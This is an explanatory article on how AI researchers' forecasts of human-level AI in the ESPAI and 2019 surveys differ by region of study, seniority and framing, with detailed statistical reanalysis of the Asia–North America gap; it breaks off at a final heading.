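# How AI researchers' timeline forecasts differ by region, seniority and subfield

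## What the surveys ask and how groups are compared

An AI timeline forecast estimates when machines will reach a stated level of ability, most often the ability to do everything that people can do. No established method exists for making such forecasts, so one common approach is to ask AI researchers. Since 2016, several teams have emailed researchers who published at leading AI conferences, asked them for dates or probabilities, and combined the answers into a single year. In the 2016 survey that year was 2061, but respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 44 years sooner than those who took theirs in North America. How much such a difference means depends on what exactly respondents forecast, how the analysts combined the answers, and how they sorted respondents into groups.

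### Two definitions of human-level AI

The main series of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its central question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, defines HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The full question asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

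This is a demanding standard, since HLMI is delayed as long as people remain better or cheaper at even one task. Grace and colleagues adapted it from the definition in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which required only that a machine could do most professions about as well as a typical person. Other things being equal, weaker definitions like this should produce earlier dates.

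A smaller random share of ESPAI respondents forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The FAOL forecasts are decades later than those for HLMI, although one would expect the dates to be close because occupations consist of tasks. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of FAOL within 122 years. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

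Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint on the 2023 edition, that they do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ. They point out that only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, and that the FAOL question follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may change how people think about automating all occupations. Whatever the reason, groups have to be compared on the same question, because comparing one group's HLMI date with another's FAOL date would introduce a gap of about 70 years from the difference in questions alone.

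### The surveys

The table covers the 2016, 2022 and 2023 editions of ESPAI and a 2019 survey of a similar population by a separate team, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). NeurIPS (called NIPS in the first row) and ICML are the two big machine learning conferences. The 2023 edition of ESPAI added a third machine learning conference (ICLR), two general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a machine learning journal (JMLR).

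| Survey | Fieldwork | Authors sampled from | Replies (response rate) | HLMI forecasts | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 3 May–28 June 2016 | NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 (21%) | 259 | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 September–13 October 2019; corrected version 10–14 March 2020 | NeurIPS and ICML 2018 | 524 (20%) | 289 | 2060 (weaker definition) |
| ESPAI 2022 | 12 June–3 August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | 738 (17%) | 461 | 2060 |
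| ESPAI 2023 | 5–24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR 2022 | 2,778 (15%) | 1,714 | 2047 |

The number of HLMI forecasts matters more for group comparisons than the number of replies. Each ESPAI respondent saw a random subset of the questions, to keep the survey short, so the survey with 738 replies has only 461 HLMI forecasts to divide among regions or career stages.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) first gave the 2022 result as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. The 2019 figure refers to a different event, because Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts warns that because of such rewording, much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own. This problem does not affect comparisons between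 groups within the 2019 survey, since everyone in the main sample answered about the same event.

### From three answers to a group's date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance that HLMI arrives within 10 years, a 50% chance within 30 and a 90% chance within 80. The analysts fit a smooth curve through the three points to get the probability for all the years in between.

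The curve they use is the cumulative gamma distribution. It starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, and two numbers fix its form: a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total come to 1. For each respondent a computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the three points, by least squares: it makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible.

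Next comes the averaging. For every future year, the analysts take the probability that each respondent's curve assigns to that year and compute the plain mean. With N respondents,

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N.

This mean curve is the aggregate forecast, and the 50% year is the year it reaches 50%. The analysts calculate a group's 50% year by running the same procedure on only that group's members.

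The averaging is over probabilities, and this has consequences that are easy to miss. Take two researchers whose curves have shape 1, which makes them exponential. The first has a 50% point at 10 years and the second at 100, so their curves are

F₁(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10) and F₂(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/100).

The mean of the two researchers' curves reaches 50% at about 26 years, the solution to 2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1. By then the first researcher puts the chance at 83.5% and the second at 16.5%. The pair's 50% point is therefore earlier than 55 years, which is halfway between their individual 50% points of 10 and 100 years.

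People with short horizons affect the aggregate more. Doubling the second researcher's 50% point from 100 to 200 years moves the aggregate from 26 to about 32, while doubling the first researcher's from 10 to 20 moves it to about 41. A group's 50% year can therefore be early either because most of its members expect HLMI fairly soon or because a sizeable minority expects it very soon while the rest expect it late, and readers can't tell which from the year alone.

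Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of all the shapes and the median of all the scales, and drew one curve from those two numbers. For the pair above, this method gives exactly 55 years, because the median of two scales is their midpoint. The two methods differ much less on real samples. In the 2019 data they gave nearly the same 50% year, and when Zhang and colleagues reran the 2016 answers with their own method, they got 2058 instead of 2061. The choice of method can still matter for small groups with a few extreme forecasts.

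Both methods also assume that HLMI will eventually arrive, because the gamma curve always reaches 100% in the end. Some respondents think it may never arrive. In the 2023 edition, the analysts entered answers such as "never" as 100 million years, and they report that the exact size of that number made no difference to their results.

### Two ways of putting the question

The three pairs can come from either of two questions. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until they think an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that it will have happened by set dates, which for most events were 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50, a mistake from an early edition that AI Impacts kept so that the results would stay comparable.

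Both framings ask for points on the same curve, but people answer them very differently. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., journal version 2025) reports that fixed years produced later forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so the ESPAI analysts give both equal weight.

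Comparisons between groups can mislead if the groups received the two framings in different proportions. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone who gets the fixed-probabilities version has an exponential curve that reaches 50% at 17 years, and everyone who gets the other version has one that reaches 50% at 34. An even mix then gives about 24 years, which happens to match the 2023 survey's overall result. A group in which 70% got the fixed-probabilities version would come out at about 21 years, and a group in which only 30% did would come out at about 27. The groups would differ by more than six years even though their members held the same views.

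Random assignment makes a lopsided split between the two framings unlikely in large groups. The 2023 survey assigned the framings in a one-to-one ratio, so a 70–30 split practically never happens among 200 people. Among 20 people, a split at least that lopsided happens about one time in nine. Analysts can correct for an uneven split by weighting the two framings equally within each group, or by including the framing in a regression alongside region, seniority and the other variables. The 2016 and 2019 papers both include such a regression.

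### How the surveys sort respondents

A respondent's region is that of their undergraduate institution. For the 2016 survey, the research team looked this up on academic websites and LinkedIn profiles and used it as a proxy for country of origin. A person who studied in Beijing and has worked in California ever since counts as Asian, and Grace and colleagues note that many of their Asian respondents had left Asia. The proxy can also get origin wrong, because some students go abroad for their first degree. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that it misclassifies up to 20% of people. If those errors are unrelated to timelines, they mix the groups and make a true difference by origin look smaller than it is.

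The 2016 survey measured seniority as the number of years since a respondent began a PhD. Zhang and colleagues instead counted years since the undergraduate degree, which they treated as a proxy for age. The two measures will mostly rank people in the same order, but they aren't interchangeable, particularly for people who worked for some years before graduate school.

Citation counts come from public profiles such as Google Scholar. For the 2016 survey, the team collected them in February 2017, about eight months after the survey closed. Analysts usually take the logarithm of the count because a few highly cited researchers would otherwise dominate the analysis. The 2016 respondents averaged about 2,740 citations each, but the average of their logged counts corresponds to about 365 citations.

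Analysts usually classify respondents' employers as academia or industry, either by asking respondents or by checking their profiles. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, so some evidently counted as both. People in industry also reply less often. When the 2023 team looked up random samples of people who had and had not answered, it found that those in industry responded at 61% of the base rate. The industry respondents in such a survey may therefore be unusual in ways that their profiles do not show.

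Subfield is the most loosely measured of the five traits. The surveys in the table chose people by where they had published, so everyone in the first three rows has published at a machine learning conference, whatever else they work on. The 2023 edition did ask respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest. But analysts have mostly relied on separate surveys of other conferences and societies to reach roboticists or researchers on general AI, and those surveys differ in date and wording as well as in who answered.

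### Gaps, ratios and chance

If one group puts its 50% point at 30 years and another at 60, the gap is 30 years and the horizon ratio is 2. If both groups then halve their horizons, to 15 and 30 years, the gap halves but the ratio is still 2. In the real data, the overall HLMI horizon fell from about 37 years in the 2022 survey to 24 in the 2023 survey. The same proportional fall in every group would shrink every gap by about a third without changing the ratios.

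The ratio between two groups' waiting times can change even when neither group changes its forecast. If one group predicts 2040 and the other 2070, their waits in 2020 are 20 and 50 years, a ratio of 2.5. By 2030 the waits are 10 and 40 years, and the ratio is 4. When comparing surveys from different years, it helps to look at both the ratio and the gap in years.

Regressions in this literature use the logarithm of each person's waiting time, so belonging to a group multiplies the wait by e^b, where *b* is the group's coefficient. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.34 in 2016, a factor of 0.71, or waits about 29% shorter. In 2019 it was −0.57, a factor of 0.57, or waits 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2019 result in their text as 57% shorter, which treats the coefficient itself as a percentage. This error is minor for small coefficients and grows with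 larger ones.

Some differences between groups will also arise by chance. If the 259 HLMI forecasts of 2016 split by region the way the respondents as a whole did, about 79 came from people with first degrees from Asia, 66 from people with first degrees from North America and 18 from people with first degrees from the Middle East. Sampling error falls with the square root of the group's size, so the date for a group of 18 is roughly twice as uncertain as the date for a group of 79. The ESPAI analysts estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means they redraw the respondents at random thousands of times, allowing repeats, and measure how much the aggregate curve changes.

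Testing many traits raises the chance of a false positive. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent comparisons where no real difference exists have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Holm's correction, a standard safeguard, ranks the results by p-value. It compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that fails. Zhang and colleagues state that none of the significant predictors of HLMI timelines in their regressions would remain significant after this correction, and they ask anyone who cites those results to mention this.

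That caveat also applies to the framing effect, which appeared in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys too. So if a difference fails the correction in a sample of 289 people, that is weak evidence that the difference doesn't exist. A better test is whether it appears again in a survey of a different set of researchers.

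## The 2016 survey: Asia against North America

In the 2016 survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years (by 2046), compared with 74 years (by 2090) for those with a first degree from North America. Forecasts differed slightly more between the two countries with the most respondents, at 28 years for people who had studied in China and 76 for those who had studied in the United States. Grace and colleagues call the country figures medians, but calculated them in the same way as the regional ones.

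Many respondents seem not to have known how divided their field was. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist. MIT Technology Review's *Experts Predict When Artificial Intelligence Will Exceed Human Performance* called the gap between Asian and North American forecasts "a big difference that is hard to explain." How much of that gap needs explaining depends on who was in each group and how much remains after accounting for chance and respondents' other traits.

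### Who was in each group

Grace and colleagues looked up where 406 respondents had studied, and did the same for a random sample of 399 authors who had not responded to the invitation.

| Region of undergraduate study | Share of respondents | Share of non-respondents | HLMI forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 68 |
| Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 58 |
| North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 64 |
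| Middle East | 7.1% | 6.3% | 21, together with "other" |
| Other | 1.5% | 1.3% | (see above) |
| Unknown | 8.4% | 12.5% | none |

People educated in Asia were a little less likely to reply, but none of the regional differences between the two columns of shares is statistically significant, so uneven response rates across regions probably did not distort the survey much. People with strong views may still have replied more often in one region than in another. The team tried to limit this by keeping the survey to about 12 minutes and not mentioning its subject in the invitation.

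The regional HLMI groups add up to 211 people, but the survey collected 259 HLMI forecasts. Respondents whose region is unknown should account for about 22 of the missing 48, and Grace and colleagues do not explain the rest.

Of the 68 respondents in the Asian group, 36 had studied in China, 20 in India and 12 elsewhere in Asia. The Chinese respondents alone don't account for the group's early date. Their curve reaches 50% at 28 years, so it must be slightly above 50% at 30 years, when the average for the whole group is 50%. The other 32 respondents must therefore average slightly below 50% at 30 years. If the curves are roughly exponential, those 32 would reach 50% at about 32 or 33 years, still far earlier than the North Americans.

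The mix of regions also affects the survey's headline year. Suppose everyone from Asia gave an exponential curve that reached 50% at 30 years, and everyone from North America gave one that reached 50% at 74. A sample with equal numbers of each would reach 50% at about 46 years, close to the whole survey's 45. With three Asian respondents for every North American, it would reach 50% at about 37 years, and with the opposite ratio, at about 58. A change in who published at the conferences could therefore move the headline year by two decades even if no one changed their forecast.

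### The regression

Comparing group curves cannot show whether region itself goes with earlier forecasts or whether the groups differ in some other trait that does. Grace and colleagues therefore ran a regression on individual forecasts. For each respondent they found T, the number of years until that person's own fitted curve reaches 50%, and modelled its logarithm:

log T = a + b(region) + c·(female) + d·(log citations) + e·(seniority) + f·(fixed-probabilities framing) + error

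The regression was robust, meaning that it gave outliers less weight than ordinary least squares does, so a few extremely distant dates could not dominate the result. Asia is the baseline, so each regional coefficient *b* measures a difference from Asia on the log scale, and e^b is the region's horizon divided by Asia's. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the coefficient. For North America, it is 0.64 to 1.46 on the log scale, or ratios of 1.9 to 4.3.

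| Region, compared with Asia | Coefficient | Standard error | Horizon ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.05 | 0.21 | 2.9 | 1.9 to 4.3 | below 0.00001 |
| Europe | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 | 0.016 |
| Middle East | −0.23 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.54 |
| Other | −0.27 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.4 | 0.63 |

Among respondents of the same gender, seniority and citation count who received the same framing, those educated in North America expected to wait nearly three times as long as those educated in Asia. Neither seniority (0.10) nor citations (−0.10) had a detectable effect.

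Grace and colleagues write that they standardized the inputs. These ratios are valid only if they did not also rescale the regional variables, because e^b would then no longer be a ratio between two groups. They seem to have left those variables alone. The standard error for the Middle East is almost twice that for North America, as one would expect for a much smaller group, and rescaling would have removed most of that difference.

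The result for North America remains significant after Holm's correction. The regression has eight predictors, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and North America's is below 0.00001. Europe's p-value is the next smallest at 0.016, which is above the threshold of 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The European difference may still be real, but the 2016 data alone are much stronger evidence for a gap between Asia and North America than for one between Asia and Europe.

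The regression's ratio of 2.9 is somewhat higher than the raw ratio of about 2.5 (74 divided by 30). For the United States and China, the raw ratio is 2.7. The regression and raw ratios can differ because the regression adjusts for other traits, and because the spread of opinion can differ between groups, in which case North American forecasts are not just Asian forecasts multiplied by a fixed factor. But sampling error alone could easily produce the discrepancy, since the regression's interval runs from 1.9 to 4.3.

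A ratio of nearly three still leaves plenty of overlap between individuals. From the group sizes and the standard error one can work out roughly how much people from the same region differ:

standard deviation ≈ 0.208 / √(1/64 + 1/68) ≈ 1.2 on the log scale.

A difference of one standard deviation from the regional norm therefore multiplies or divides the wait by about 3.3, which is more than the difference between the two regions. If the logarithms of the waits are normally distributed, a random respondent from Asia would expect HLMI sooner than a random respondent from North America about 73% of the time. Where somebody studied helps predict their timeline, but it leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

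These results could equally mean that North Americans gave unusually late dates, although the baseline also makes it easy to conclude that Asians gave unusually early ones. The coefficients for the Middle East and the remaining regions are both slightly negative, so respondents there gave dates at least as early as those from Asia, though the small groups make this uncertain. Europeans were about halfway between North Americans and everyone else on the log scale. Pooling regions hides this pattern, as in the 2023 edition, where Grace and colleagues reported an 11-year gap between Asia and all other regions combined.

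### What the regression leaves out

The regression has no variable for employer, area of research or the country where a respondent worked. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the team did ask respondents on the last page of the questionnaire whether they worked in industry, academia or elsewhere, and what their main areas of research were.

An omitted trait can produce a regional gap only if it affects forecasts and is more common in one region than the other. Its contribution to the regional coefficient is roughly its effect on log waits multiplied by the difference in how common it is. If working in industry halved people's waits, an effect of −0.69, and the share working in industry were 20 percentage points higher among respondents from Asia, that would account for 0.14 of the coefficient of 1.05. The ratio would then fall from 2.9 to about 2.5. A trait whose frequency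 differed by 50 points would have to change waits by a factor of about eight to account for the whole gap. No single difference in employer or subfield seems likely to have so large an effect, though several smaller differences could add up.

The country where respondents currently work is harder to rule out as an explanation. It probably overlaps heavily with region of study, since most people working in Asia presumably took their first degree there. If local research culture shapes forecasts, part of the regression's apparent effect of education could come from where people work instead.

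The question's framing can't explain the gap. Even if everyone from Asia had received the fixed-probabilities version and everyone from North America the other one, the regions' forecasts would have differed by a factor of only 1.4. The regression also adjusts for framing.

The regression applies the same regional ratio, 2.9, to both framings, so it does not allow for a proportionally wider gap under one of them. For a man educated in Asia with average citations and seniority, its coefficients imply a wait of about 38 years under fixed years and 27 under fixed probabilities. For his North American counterpart, they imply 110 and 78. The gap is therefore 71 years under fixed years and 51 under fixed probabilities, but these figures depend on the assumption that the ratio is the same in both. An interaction term between region and framing would have tested that assumption.

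The direction of the gap between the Asian and North American forecasts is more reliable than its exact size of 44 years, because the North American date depends more on the shape of the assumed curve. Across all regions, the median fixed-years answers were a 1% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40. Answers like these don't include a year with a 50% chance, so the analysts estimate one by extending a gamma curve past the last answer. For these three numbers, the gamma curve reaches 50% at roughly 60 years, whereas an exponential curve through the same 30% would reach it at 78 years. The Asian date of 30 years lies within the range that the question covered, but the North American date of 74 years lies well outside it.

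### The forecasts for jobs

A smaller set of respondents forecast when machines could take over particular jobs. The HLMI question and the job questions are both labeled "1 of 7" in the questionnaire, which suggests that each respondent got one or the other. Before forecasting FAOL, those who got the job questions also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and forecast a date for it. The table shows how many years after 2016 each region's averaged curve reaches 50%. The last column divides the North American figure by the Asian one.

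| Forecast | Asia | Europe | North America | Gap between North America and Asia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 | 1.31 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 2.02 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 | 1.13 |
| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 64.4 | 1.62 |

The job labels here come from the 2018 journal version. The preprint has the same regional numbers, but in it Grace and colleagues attached three of the labels to different rows. They labeled the row with 31 years for Asia and 41 for North America as truck drivers, and the row with 10 and 20 years as surgeons. The journal's labels must be right, because respondents as a whole put truck driving at 2027 and surgery at 2053.

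Respondents from Asia gave earlier dates than North Americans in every row, but the size of the difference varies a lot. The two groups nearly agreed on truck drivers. For retail salespeople, their forecasts differed by a factor of two, even though both groups expected machines to be able to do the job within about 20 years, so the disagreement isn't confined to the distant future. The gap for AI researchers is larger in years than the gap for salespeople, but the ratio is only 1.13. All of these ratios are below the 2.5 for the HLMI forecasts.

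Europeans aren't always in the middle either. They gave the earliest date of the three regions for AI researchers, 29 years before respondents from Asia, and the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons. If the regions differed only by a constant factor in how fast they expected all of AI to progress, their order would be the same in every row.

Part of this irregularity is probably noise. If the job questions went to the 93 respondents who gave no HLMI forecast, and they split by region like the rest, about 28 of them came from Asia and 24 from North America. If job forecasts also vary between people as much as HLMI forecasts do, a ratio between two such groups would have to exceed about 1.9 to be distinguishable from no difference, and only the ratio for retail salespeople does. Five rows that differ in the same direction are not five independent confirmations, because the same people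 answered all the job questions in one sitting.

Another problem with the two longest forecasts is that small differences between low probabilities can turn into gaps of decades or centuries. The fixed-years version of the job questions stopped at 50 years, when the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI researchers would be automatable and a 3% chance of FAOL. With an exponential curve, a 10% chance within 50 years implies a 50% chance after 329 years, while a 5% chance implies a 50% chance after 676.

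One sign of this problem is in the Asian column, which gives 109 years until AI researchers can be automated but 104 until all occupations can. AI research is one of those occupations, so a consistent forecaster can't expect all occupations to become automatable before AI research does. If every individual curve were consistent in this way, the averages would be too. So either some respondents contradicted themselves, or the fitted curves crossed beyond the years that respondents had answered about.

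The jobs table also limits what one can conclude from the 30-year HLMI forecast by respondents from Asia. Respondents from Asia who forecast FAOL put it 104 years away, three and a half times as far as those who forecast HLMI. For North Americans the ratio was 2.3. Respondents from Asia who thought about occupations thus gave a later date than North Americans who thought about tasks, 104 years against 74. Respondents from Asia gave earlier dates than North Americans under either wording, but changing the wording moved their forecast by more than the gap between the regions.

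### Where respondents studied and where they worked

The figures of 30 and 74 years are for respondents educated in Asia and North America, who did not necessarily work there. Many of those educated in Asia had left the continent, though Grace and colleagues do not report how many.

The gap by workplace depends heavily on how many of the 68 respondents educated in Asia had moved to North America. Suppose half had moved and kept the views typical of people educated in Asia. Grouped by workplace, these 34 people and the 64 who had studied in North America would together reach 50% at about 53 years, assuming exponential curves. The gap between people working in the two regions would then be 23 years instead of 44. If those who moved had instead adopted their new colleagues' views, respondents who stayed in Asia would have to reach 50% in under 30 years to produce the observed average, and the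 gap by workplace would be wider than the gap by education. The published regression omits respondents' current country, which would have distinguished these two cases.

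## Later surveys: whether the regional gap persisted

In 2019, 2022 and 2023, as in 2016, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those educated in North America. In relative terms, the gap may hardly have changed. Grace and colleagues reported a gap of 11 years for 2023, against 44 years in 2016, but the two figures compare Asia with different groups, and all the forecasts became shorter between the two surveys.

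### The 2019 survey

The 2019 survey was the first chance to check whether the 2016 result held in a new sample. Zhang and colleagues collected 289 usable forecasts of their weaker version of HLMI and ran a regression similar to the one from 2016. The only predictors in their first model are gender, region and years since the undergraduate degree, and the baseline region is North America instead of Asia.

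| Region, compared with North America | Coefficient | Standard error | Horizon ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | −0.472 | 0.229 | 0.62 | 0.40 to 0.98 |
| Europe | −0.207 | 0.273 | 0.81 | 0.48 to 1.39 |
| Other | 0.201 | 0.658 | 1.22 | 0.34 to 4.44 |

Respondents from Asia expected to wait 38% less time than North Americans. Europeans were again in the middle, but their interval is too wide to separate them from either group. For a man who finished his degree an average number of years ago, the model's intercept implies a wait of about 67 years if he was educated in North America and about 42 if he was from Asia. The gap of 25 years compares with 51 to 71 in the same calculation for 2016.

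In their text, Zhang and colleagues say that the Asian timelines were 49% shorter. They seem to have taken the Asian coefficient of −0.495 from a larger model and read it as a percentage, as they did with the framing effect. That model adds citation count, type of workplace, conference, familiarity with AI safety, the question's framing and how good or bad the respondent expects HLMI to be. The Asian coefficient barely changes with these added, so they do not account for the gap in 2019. The result for workplace is useful because the 2016 regression had no variable for employer.

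Zhang and colleagues also write that only framing significantly predicts timelines in the larger model, but their table also marks Asia as significant at the 5% level. Asia's coefficient of −0.495, with a standard error of 0.230, gives a p-value of about 0.03. In the smaller model, Asia's p-value is about 0.04. Neither result is significant after Holm's correction.

The correction is arguably too strict for this result, because the 2016 survey had already found a gap between Asia and North America in the same direction. As a test of that one difference, the 2019 result is moderate evidence that the gap is real, though it would be weak evidence without the 2016 survey.

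The later survey is weaker evidence about the size of the gap. Its ratio of 1.6 is well below the 2.9 from 2016, but the two coefficients differ by 0.58 with a standard error of about 0.31 (p ≈ 0.06). Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a ratio of 2.2 (95% interval 1.6 to 3.0). The different definition of HLMI could also have changed the ratio, perhaps because the regions disagree more about when machines will do every task than about when they will do 90% of them.

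Zhang and colleagues also recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016, using the original definition. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people's forecasts across the two surveys. People educated in Asia made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't. The difference was statistically significant on its own, but not in a regression that included the other demographic traits. If the 49 had the same mix as the 84, about seven had studied in Asia, far too few for a regional comparison.

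The panel is still informative about regional mix because the same people answered both times. Their 50% year for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, and a change in who answered cannot have caused that. The shift may be noise, since Zhang and colleagues found no significant change when they tested the combined forecasts. In 2016, the panel's 50% year was also four years later than the full sample's under the same method (2062 against 2058). A group with so few members from Asia should give later dates, although a four-year difference among 49 people could easily be chance.

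### The 2022 and 2023 editions

In the journal version of their paper on these two editions, Grace and colleagues report that in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. The 2023 survey collected more than six times as many HLMI forecasts as the 2016 survey.

The repeated significant results are good evidence that a regional gap persisted, but the gap could have been much smaller than in 2016. If individual forecasts varied as much in 2022 as in 2016, and the 461 HLMI forecasts split by region in the same way, a horizon ratio of about 1.3 between North America and Asia would have been enough for a significant result. With the 1,714 forecasts of 2023, the ratio needed would have been about 1.2.

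The 11-year figure comes from the 2023 preprint and compares Asia with all other regions combined. Grace and colleagues mention it in their check for participation bias, in which they looked for links between respondents' demographic traits and their views on HLMI. Most traits had little influence on those views, except that region of study was linked to when respondents expected HLMI.

Region made less difference to how good or bad respondents expected HLMI to be. The median chance of an extremely good outcome was 15% among respondents from Asia and 10% among those from North America, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups. Respondents from Asia were not more hopeful on every question, since their median chance of AI causing human extinction, asked about separately, was 10%, compared with 5% for both North America and Europe.

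Uneven response rates could distort the 2023 sample slightly. The team compared 369 people who had replied with 589 who had not, and found that people in Asia replied at 84% of the base rate. Payment may have contributed. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the choice of rewards depended on a participant's country. The preprint reports that people in some countries could only direct the money to charity. The paid pilot group had replied much more often than the unpaid one, so a less attractive reward could well have reduced the response rate.

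*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces that Tom Adamczewski has reanalyzed the 2023 data and released open-source code that anyone can use for their own analyses. The ESPAI team has also published the anonymized responses. If they include region of study, it would be easy to calculate separate 50% years for Asia and North America, which would be much better to compare with 2016 than the 11-year figure.

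### The 2024 edition

The latest survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It covered researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues that the previous edition covered. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10%. The analysts then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. These respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2098.

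Portfolio's article gives the overall dates but no regional breakdown. The overall HLMI horizon fell from 24 years in 2023 to 18 in 2024. If every region's horizon shrank in the same proportion, the gap between Asia and everyone else would have fallen from 11 years to about 8. A gap of 8 years in the 2024 data would therefore not be a sign of convergence.

All of these forecasts, including the 2024 ones, predate the AI models released in 2025 and 2026, so they can't show whether researchers' reactions to those models differed by region.

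### From 44 years to 11

The 2016 figure compares Asia with North America, where researchers forecast the latest dates. The 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions combined, including Europe and the Middle East, where forecasts in 2016 were earlier than in North America. Pooling these regions with North America makes the gap smaller even if no forecasts change.

The 2016 data allow a rough estimate of how much smaller. Of the 211 people whose region and HLMI forecast are both available, 68 had studied in Asia, or 32%. Suppose that these 211 people together reached 50% at 45 years, as the full sample did, and that the group from Asia had an exponential curve reaching 50% at 30 years. After 45 years, that curve stands at 65%. The other 68% of the sample must then average 43% at 45 years to bring the overall figure to 50%:

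0.32 × 65% + 0.68 × 43% ≈ 50%.

An exponential curve that is at 43% after 45 years reaches 50% after about 55 years. The 2016 gap was therefore about 25 years instead of 44 when measured the same way as in 2023.

The whole sample's forecast horizon fell from 45 years to 24, so the regional comparison also needs to be adjusted for that change. If every region's horizon had fallen in the same proportion, a 25-year gap would have shrunk to between 13 and 14 years.

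| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Asia and North America, 2016 | 44 years |
| Asia and all other regions, 2016 (estimate) | 25 years |
| The same, scaled to the shorter horizon of 2023 (estimate) | 13.5 years |
| Asia and all other regions, 2023 | 11 years |

The gap seems to have narrowed by 33 years. About 19 of those years come from the change of comparison group and about 12 from the shorter horizon. The remaining two or three years are too few to interpret, given how rough the estimates are.

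The horizon ratios lead to a similar conclusion. When two groups are averaged, the combined 50% point always lies between theirs. In 2023 the overall horizon was 24 years and the gap was 11, so the horizon must have been between 13 and 24 years for the group from Asia and between 24 and 35 for everyone else. The ratio was therefore between about 1.5 and 1.8, whatever the shape of the curves. If the curves were exponential and 40% of respondents had studied in Asia, the horizons would have been about 18 and 29 years, a ratio of 1.6. Shares of 30% or 60% give almost the same ratio.

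In 2016, the ratio of everyone else's forecast to Asia's was 55 to 30, or about 1.8. With only 68 people from Asia and 143 from elsewhere, sampling error alone puts that ratio anywhere between about 1.3 and 2.6. The 2019 regression implies a ratio of about 1.5, if the sample had roughly equal numbers of North Americans and Europeans. The ratio in the third survey was about 1.6, so the three surveys show no clear trend.

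The gap between Asia and North America in 2023 could still have been much larger than 11 years. If both regions' 2016 horizons shrank in proportion to the overall horizon, they would be 16 years for Asia and 39 for North America, a gap of 23 years. If North America's horizon was instead 1.6 times Asia's, as in 2019, and Asia's was 18 years, the gap would be about 11 years. The published figures fit both possibilities, so it remains unclear whether North Americans in particular moved closer to respondents from Asia.

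The 2023 edition also sampled from six venues instead of two, which could have changed the gap if the additional venues attracted people with different views. According to the preprint, respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample where the team checked, which makes a large effect less likely. But two samples can have the same overall forecast date and different regional gaps.

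### Whether a changed regional mix moved the headline year

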